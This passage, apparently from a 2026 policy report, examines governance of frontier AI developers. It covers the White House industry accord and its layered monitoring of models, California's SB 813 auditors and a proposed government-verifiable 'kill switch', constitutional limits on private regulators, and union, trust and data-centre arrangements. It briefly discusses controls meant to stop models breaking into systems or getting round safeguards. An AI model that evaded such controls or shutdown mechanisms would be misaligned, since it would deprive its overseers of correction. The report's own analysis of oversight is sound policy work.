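He also expects developers to want their rivals inspected, because any given rule costs some companies more than others. This is plausible for a rule that mainly affects one company, but less so for a lax practice that saves them all money, such as a short testing period. Nasdaq's dealers competed with one another and still protected a pricing convention that was profitable for all of them.

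The supervising agency is a stronger safeguard. It could order the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the result was inadequate. It could also act against developers directly and penalise the body for failing to enforce its rules. But the SEC had similar powers over the NASD from 1975 and did not open its formal inquiry until 1994, so outsiders need a way to press the agency to act. Thomas would let a developer appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court, but he describes no way for a hospital association to complain that a test was too easy.

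Membership would extend to any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models now meet. Thomas wants the agency to control the threshold, since established developers could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote. They would be in roughly the same position as the hospitals, except that they could avoid the rules by staying out of the American market.

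Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as high salaries and money from industry, but he doubts that it ever would. Congress has already done some of this for bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from the banks it oversees and sets its own pay scales, though it doesn't pay salaries of $1 million a year. The case for a private body therefore rests mostly on what Congress is likely to pass, and the new Congress may see that differently.

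### The White House accord

In September the administration endorsed a one-page text from the industry instead of Bessent's plan. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to the speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some officials helped shape it. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the lunch but did not sign.

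Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control. The first monitors each company's models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities and prevents them from breaking into other systems. An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee make up the other three layers, and all of them oversee the first.

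The accord does not provide for companies to assess each other, although Elon Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate*. Google will not inspect Meta, and neither will see the other's audit. Peer assessment might be an improvement on self-assessment.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an audit it had never ordered would therefore be taking a legal risk, though a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false.

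In December the companies accepted some deadlines, which make it easier to check whether they are keeping their promises. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are not due until 31 January. An auditor who starts work in early January may therefore have no minimum standard to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The promise about directors is weaker still, because each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement reported by CNA.

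### The committee of about ten people

On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that he did not name them or explain how they would work. Five days later, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force made up mainly of officials.

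Clayton, its chair, is the director of national intelligence and ran the SEC during Trump's first term. The vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and the vice-president and the defence secretary are also members. The charter lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as its two external participants, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but neither represents an affected group.

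Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026). Hospitals and water companies count as critical infrastructure, so they should at least get a hearing. But they have no right to a reply, while the AI companies have a standing channel. Clayton and the national cyber director lead a working group on the accord, and the six signatories met officials in December to settle the dates.

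The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to report, so its report is due in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it also asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models. The charter's most concrete idea is to examine whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards.

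Defenders of the accord present it as a first step. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it tries to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of developers' decisions. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by legislation.

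An agreement among six companies can start in weeks, while a statute may take years. But companies that wrote their own promises can drop them just as quickly, and affected groups would have no way to object.

The accord may still lead to a formal self-regulatory body. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set one up for safety and security standards. The signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have filed suits accusing developers of coordinating the pace of AI development. Hassabis's proposed body could face the same accusation if it coordinated a slowdown. As a temporary answer, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that antitrust law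 doesn't reach. Lasting protection would need a statute, which would give Congress a chance to add seats for other groups.

### How California's stakeholder bodies became auditors

California's SB 813 first proposed something that sounded much closer to a stakeholder body. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm the models caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

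The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that by May the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If a hospital had sued over an attack that used a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had been careful, and the hospital would have had to rebut that. The private bodies would still have had valuable protection to sell, and if several of them could offer it, a developer would have had good reason to choose the most lenient.

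Despite these organisations' name, the bill did not clearly require them to include stakeholders. Its official digests, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describe a private entity with an acceptable plan for reducing risk. Stakeholders would have advised the attorney general on the requirements for such plans, but the digests mention no seats or votes for them.

In January 2026 the bill was amended to remove the presumption and create a state commission. The commission would designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Its members would have been industry experts, academics and public officials, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. This was the closest the bill came to creating a public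 board, though the commission had no place for affected groups. Later amendments dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. It keeps a role for stakeholders, but only an advisory one. The agency must convene working groups to gather stakeholders' views on standards and on the criteria for IVOs, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. A hospital association could use that report to show legislators that the agency had heard its warning, but the digest describes no right to make the agency act on the warning.

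The law does not require developers to order an audit. According to Mondaq, if somebody sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker protection than immunity, and it may not always help the developer. A hospital suing a developer, for example, could cite an audit that found a broken filter the developer never repaired. A developer that expects a bad result can avoid this risk by not ordering an audit.

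A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. Auditors can't have a financial interest that would be likely to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for ten years. These are sensible rules against several routes to capture, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and registration can't remove it.

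The scope of the audits also seems to have narrowed. A version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on compliance with state law. Mondaq's account of the enacted laws mentions only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the scope has narrowed in this way, an auditor could approve a developer that followed its own published safety framework, even if that framework gave hospitals no time to prepare.

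In a statement on the signing, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. On 18 September, Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year, so the agency has to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027. The order also called for national experts to help the agency recommend stronger measures by 16 November. Mondaq's account doesn't name the experts or mention any seats for affected groups.

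The experts' subjects were more ambitious than anything in the two laws. They included placing IVO staff inside frontier companies, having IVOs verify the companies' safety reports, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify. Such a switch would give California its first real power to stop a model, but deciding who could use it would be hard. A hospital under attack might want the model shut off at once, while another might be using the same model to find the security hole the attackers had come through.

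### What the Constitution lets a private body decide

An American self-regulatory body with real power would also have to survive in court. The Supreme Court ended the industrial codes of the 1930s in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), a case about Brooklyn slaughterhouse owners convicted of breaking the live poultry code. The Court objected that Congress had let the president approve codes with almost no standard to guide him, and added that letting trade associations make laws for their own industries was "unknown to our law".

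*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) went further. A statute had let the producers of two thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half the miners set maximum hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of others in the business. Congress then rewrote the scheme so that boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

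Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may assist an agency but not replace it. Courts still disagree about how much control the agency needs. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the national self-regulator for horse racing because the Federal Trade Commission could reject its rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them. Thomas would give the supervisor in his plan the same power, but only over listed subjects, so that officials couldn't take over drafting the rules.

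*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested FINRA's power to enforce its rules by expelling a brokerage firm. FINRA wanted to use a fast procedure under which the expulsion would take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that this broke the doctrine, because the firm could be out of business before any government official had looked at the case. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, but let the hearing go ahead. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, not FINRA's ordinary fines.

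An order blocking a model's release would be less final than expulsion, though a developer could lose its lead over a rival during a month's delay. Thomas leaves suspensions of released models and large fines to the supervising agency, which fits *Alpine* well. His design is more open to legal challenge before release, because a failed test would keep a model off the market without an official deciding anything. A quick agency review of every failed test would be safer. Large fines might also have to go through a court, because *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties.

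The Supreme Court's latest ruling on private organisations that help federal agencies is more favourable to such bodies. A private company administers a federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet service, and estimates how much phone companies must pay into it. Its board has seats for schools, libraries, rural health providers and low-income consumers as well as the industry. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the company was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission, which sets the policy and makes the final decisions. Under the commission's rules, the company's figures count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

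The Court's decision supports putting affected groups on a board, since the Court did not object to a board that included them. It is weaker support for letting AI safety rules take effect when an agency stays silent, because the company calculates payments under the commission's rules, while a body that decided what counts as a dangerous model would have far more discretion.

A lawful federal AI body would therefore need an agency that approved its rules before they took effect and could change and enforce them itself. The agency should also review, before it took effect, any order that shut a developer or a model out of the market. Congress would also have to say clearly what the rules were for. None of this applies to a purely voluntary scheme, such as the accord or the first stage of Hassabis's plan, because the government hasn't given it power over anyone.

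These requirements weaken one of the main arguments for self-regulation. Thomas explains that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, and he hopes that a private board beyond the president's reach will protect AI policy from sudden political swings. But the agency must be able to overrule the board, and the president controls the agency. The board's independence would mainly mean that officials had to overrule it openly. That would be useful if the agency had to give public reasons that a court could review, as Thomas recommends. This arrangement would still be a clear improvement on the private phone calls of June.

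A state body would face another test under antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a state board run by active members of the market it regulates can break antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. If California gave developers control of an AI board, the state would have to review the board's decisions, not just appoint its members.

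The example council would also need changes. Developers hold four of its nine votes, and private delegates could outvote the three officials and delay a rival's model by up to 60 days. That looks like the coal producers setting hours for their competitors. If the statute were federal, the council's decision on day 25 should therefore be a proposal, which the agency would approve, change or reject by day 30. Five days might be enough because the agency's delegates would already know the case.

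The automatic delay is harder to defend, because any two affected groups can add 14 days to the wait without a vote or an official's approval. Two old Supreme Court zoning cases suggest a way to fix this. In 1917 the Court upheld a Chicago ban on billboards in residential streets, which neighbours could waive, but in 1928 it struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people. The statute could follow the Chicago model by making day 44 the normal release date and allowing release on day 30 if no more than one group objected. The developer would wait exactly as long under either version. A court might decide that only the wording had changed, but the legislature would then have set the full waiting period, and the groups could only shorten it.

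## Worker, trust and community arrangements at AI companies

Affected groups can sometimes influence an AI company even when no statute gives them a say. A union can negotiate limits on AI into a contract, a company can hand some control to a trust, and a town can bargain over a building permit. These arrangements differ in which decisions about frontier AI they affect and in whether the company can end them on its own.

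| Arrangement | Decision it reaches | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood union agreements | How studios use AI | Neither side alone while the contract runs |
| Proposed union at Google DeepMind | Pay, hours and holidays, though staff also want a say over military work | No agreement exists yet |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who sits on most of the board | Probably the founders and employees together |
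| OpenAI Foundation | Releases, through a committee that can halt them | OpenAI would need to renegotiate with state officials |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Whether individual posts stay up | Meta can stop adding to its funds |
| Saline Township settlement | Conditions at one data centre | The parties together, or a court |

### Hollywood's limits on AI

The best-known union limits on AI came from the 2023 Hollywood strikes, when writers stopped work for 148 days and actors for 118. Both unions bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios and streaming services.

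The writers' agreement did not count AI output as literary material, so a studio couldn't hand a writer a machine-written draft and pay only for a rewrite. Studios couldn't require writers to use AI and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave to writers. Actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio made a digital replica of them. A studio that wanted a wholly synthetic performer in a role a human would have played had to notify the union and offer to bargain.

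If a studio broke these rules, the unions could take it to arbitration. No studio could drop the rules while the contract ran. Even after a contract expires, US labour law generally requires employers to keep most of the contract's terms until the two sides reach a new deal or a genuine deadlock.

The writers got much less on AI training. Their union only reserved its right to argue that training on scripts was already unlawful. Even a complete ban would have bound only the studios, not developers that had collected the scripts elsewhere.

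Both contracts expired in 2026, and the unions negotiated their successors with the same alliance. Amazon and Apple take part in it because they run studios, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't. The current agreements therefore still bind employers who use AI to make films and television. They may affect what a developer can sell to a studio, but they don't control what the developer trains or releases. Similarly, a hospital workers' union could bargain over emergency shifts after a cyberattack, but the hospital couldn't promise anything about the model the attacker used.

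### Unions at AI developers

An AI developer's employees bargain with the company that trains the model, so their agreement could reach further than one with another employer. In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as joint representatives of about 1,000 people. Computer Weekly reported that 98 per cent backed the move in a vote of CWU members at the company. The vote excluded staff who hadn't joined the union, and Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise.

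The immediate cause of the union drive was a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. The staff wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work they found morally objectionable. They also wanted Google to restore a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google had published the pledge after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025 without needing anyone's agreement.

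A union contract would make such a promise harder to withdraw, though perhaps less than the staff hope. Under British law, a collective agreement isn't a binding contract unless its text states that it is. Courts can still enforce some terms once they become part of each employee's contract. A right to refuse military work could be enforced that way, but a promise about which customers Google will serve probably couldn't.

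Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, the state conciliation service. The unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope. The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The CWU accused management of treating the matter as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

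By December the organisers expected a ballot of about 1,200 people. The organisers still want the right to refuse some projects, but Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company's lawyers say bargaining can cover only matters like holiday pay and hours. If the lawyers are right, winning the ballot would oblige Google to negotiate over working conditions but not to discuss model releases. Staff also wouldn't get the votes on the board that German employees have.

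American law gives employers a similar freedom. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business, only over the effects on its staff. A developer could plausibly argue that releasing a model is the same kind of decision.

DeepMind's staff may achieve more by being hard to replace than by using the law. The campaign has included threats to stop work on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes that are mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of duties. A dispute over who has to work on a weapons project fits that description better than one over Google's choice of customers.

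A company that has rejected ethical arguments against an AI system may still abandon it for practical reasons. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) used a literature review, an incident database and a survey of practitioners to study why organisations abandon AI systems. Resistance from employees and others was one factor, but organisations often gave up for non-ethical reasons such as a lack of money or expertise. A research strike over an ethical objection would give the company a practical reason to stop, because it would be short of staff.

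Unions could also make it easier for employees to speak to outsiders. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, disclosed that its employment agreement barred researchers for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend these clauses retroactively. Changing them could help the example council learn about a safeguard that someone had quietly removed. A separate union, Prospect, has an agreement that lets it talk to Google's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement helps Prospect recruit members but does not give it the right to bargain.

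Employees have interests of their own and can use their leverage against oversight. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, then a non-profit body with full legal control of the business, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and the board could not sustain the dismissal despite its legal power. Altman was back in less than a week. Most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a worry about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the staff weren't necessarily choosing speed over safety. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.

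### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has divided control of its board between its founders and a trust. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public in November, the trust holds a special class of shares with no claim on profits. These shares let it elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, which is enough to choose the other three directors.

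Anthropic's sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic has said that the trustees consult the company about new members. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. The trust has five places, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Anthropic's founders, whom the trust was meant to check, helped choose the first trustees.

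The trust's four seats out of seven are the narrowest possible majority. One of the four also requires additional approval, according to Zinner, and anyone able to withhold it could stop the trust from filling its majority. A vacancy also leaves the trust without a majority. In early October one of its seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others. loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

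The trustees can't stop a model themselves. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the S-1 denies them authority over daily management or strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't directly dismiss the chief executive. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to overrule the managers. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

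The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions. Writing about the charter before the flotation, loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can therefore learn of some decisions in time to object, but their strongest power is over who makes them.

Anthropic's managers can't abolish the trust alone. In 2023 its legal designers described a check on the trustees, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust under the new share structure, which would mean that nobody outside the company had to agree. The employees vote through special shares, which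 the company allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. They may take the mission seriously, but they also work for the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

The founders' special share will eventually expire. Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he considers the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

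Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

Only shareholders can sue over whether the directors struck that balance. Delaware law requires them to hold, individually or together, at least 2 per cent of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, a group of hospitals could have met the $2 million threshold with about 22,500 shares. They would probably have lost a lawsuit, because a court will uphold almost any balance chosen by informed directors with no conflict of interest.

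### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. This non-profit owns 26 per cent of OpenAI's business but can appoint and remove every one of its directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Of all these arrangements, this one reaches the release decision most directly. (The board committees promised in the White House accord have no stated power to stop a model.)

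Ordinarily, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The committee's power matters when Altman wants to go ahead and the committee doesn't. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is weak evidence of how such a disagreement would be resolved, because that model had failed the company's own tests.

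The Foundation's independence is also open to doubt because many of its directors sit on the company's board too. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September, can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

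OpenAI set out these powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025, so it can't drop them on its own, but it could ask for new terms. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) in June wouldn't be surprised if it did so because the structure was hurting its share price. The attorney general is an elected official whom affected groups can lobby before the terms change, an opening they don't have at Anthropic.

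### Acting for humanity without being chosen by it

Neither the trustees nor the Foundation's directors represent affected groups as a hospital association's delegate would. Anthropic describes its trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It designed the trust to keep them free of financial interest in the company, so they do well on the test of independent funding. But no hospital, union or group of software maintainers authorised them to speak or can recall them.

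A trustee acting for humanity can still give a clinic in Kenya or a child not yet born the same weight as an American hospital. That is harder for an elected delegate, such as the hospitals' delegate on the example council, who answers to American hospitals. But as with any appointed proxy, neither the clinic nor the child could correct the trustee's mistakes. The trust could reduce this problem without changing who elects the board, for instance by letting affected groups nominate one of its five trustees, or by publishing the objections it receives and its replies.

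Meta's Oversight Board shows that a company can promise an outside body considerable power over small decisions. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but ruled that Facebook, as the company was then called, could not leave it open-ended. The company then set a term of two years. Yet in January 2025 Meta announced sweeping changes to its rules on hateful content and ended its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given, but it can let the money run out. An AI developer could copy this design for appeals by customers who lost access to a model, but the developer would still control decisions about releasing the model.

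### A data centre agreement in Michigan

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises local people benefits such as jobs, money or limits on pollution, usually in return for their support or an end to their opposition. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the human rights institute IHRB recommends such agreements for data centres because they turn consultation into enforceable commitments. It adds that the agreements depend heavily on a community's capacity and bargaining power, which vary widely.

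Saline Township, a farming area near Ann Arbor, Michigan, had limited bargaining power. In September 2025 its board refused to rezone land for a large data centre planned by the property company Related Digital. The company and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled in October, and OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate, their programme of very large data centres. The settlement was a court judgment agreed by the parties, but it served much the same purpose as an ordinary community benefits agreement.

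The parties were the township, the property company and the landowners. The company promised about $14 million, made up of $8 million for local fire departments, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. It also agreed to noise limits and a cooling system that recirculates its water. The payments came to well under 1 per cent of the project's cost, which was several billion dollars.

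The sums may look modest, but if the company breaks a promise, the township can ask the court to enforce the judgment, which the company can't cancel alone. Residents weren't parties, so they generally have to rely on the township to act. A residents' coalition that had signed its own agreement could enforce it directly, provided it could still afford a lawyer years later.

The AI industry's national promises have no comparable remedy. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that when the White House accord was signed in September, President Trump said executives had also agreed to calm opposition to data centres by supporting local schools or taking steps to cut energy costs. He suggested that data centres would have to go overseas or elsewhere if the opposition continued. A town could turn such a promise into a contract by making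 it a condition of support for a particular site.

### From one building to the model

Local communities can influence a data centre but have little influence over the models trained in it. The Saline settlement binds a property company, while OpenAI decides what to train. The settlement does not cover safety tests or release dates, and people anywhere can use a model trained there or be attacked with it.

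A developer can also get computing power from many other sites. According to figures Zvi collected from Anthropic's draft prospectus, the company plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion on chips rented from two smaller firms. If a town blocked one data centre, Anthropic could move the work to another supplier's site, and it might never have dealt with the town directly.

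A town could try to add a condition about models, such as a ban on training any that hadn't passed an independent review. The property company would have to impose it on its tenants, who could do the restricted training elsewhere. A court might also find that the condition went beyond the town's authority over land.

Refusals by many towns would have more effect, because they could make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which might slow AI development overall. But they would slow useful work along with dangerous work, and the developers with the most money would cope best. Towns that refused would also have no say in how a developer used its remaining computing power, so it might cut back on safety testing before it cut back on training.

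Of the things a town can bargain for, information may be the most useful to people elsewhere. IHRB reports that technology companies successfully lobbied for EU provisions that keep individual data centres' energy and water figures from communities and researchers. An American town could require a site to publish its monthly electricity use as a condition of support. If enough towns did this, outsiders could estimate how fast computing capacity was growing without relying on developers' announcements.
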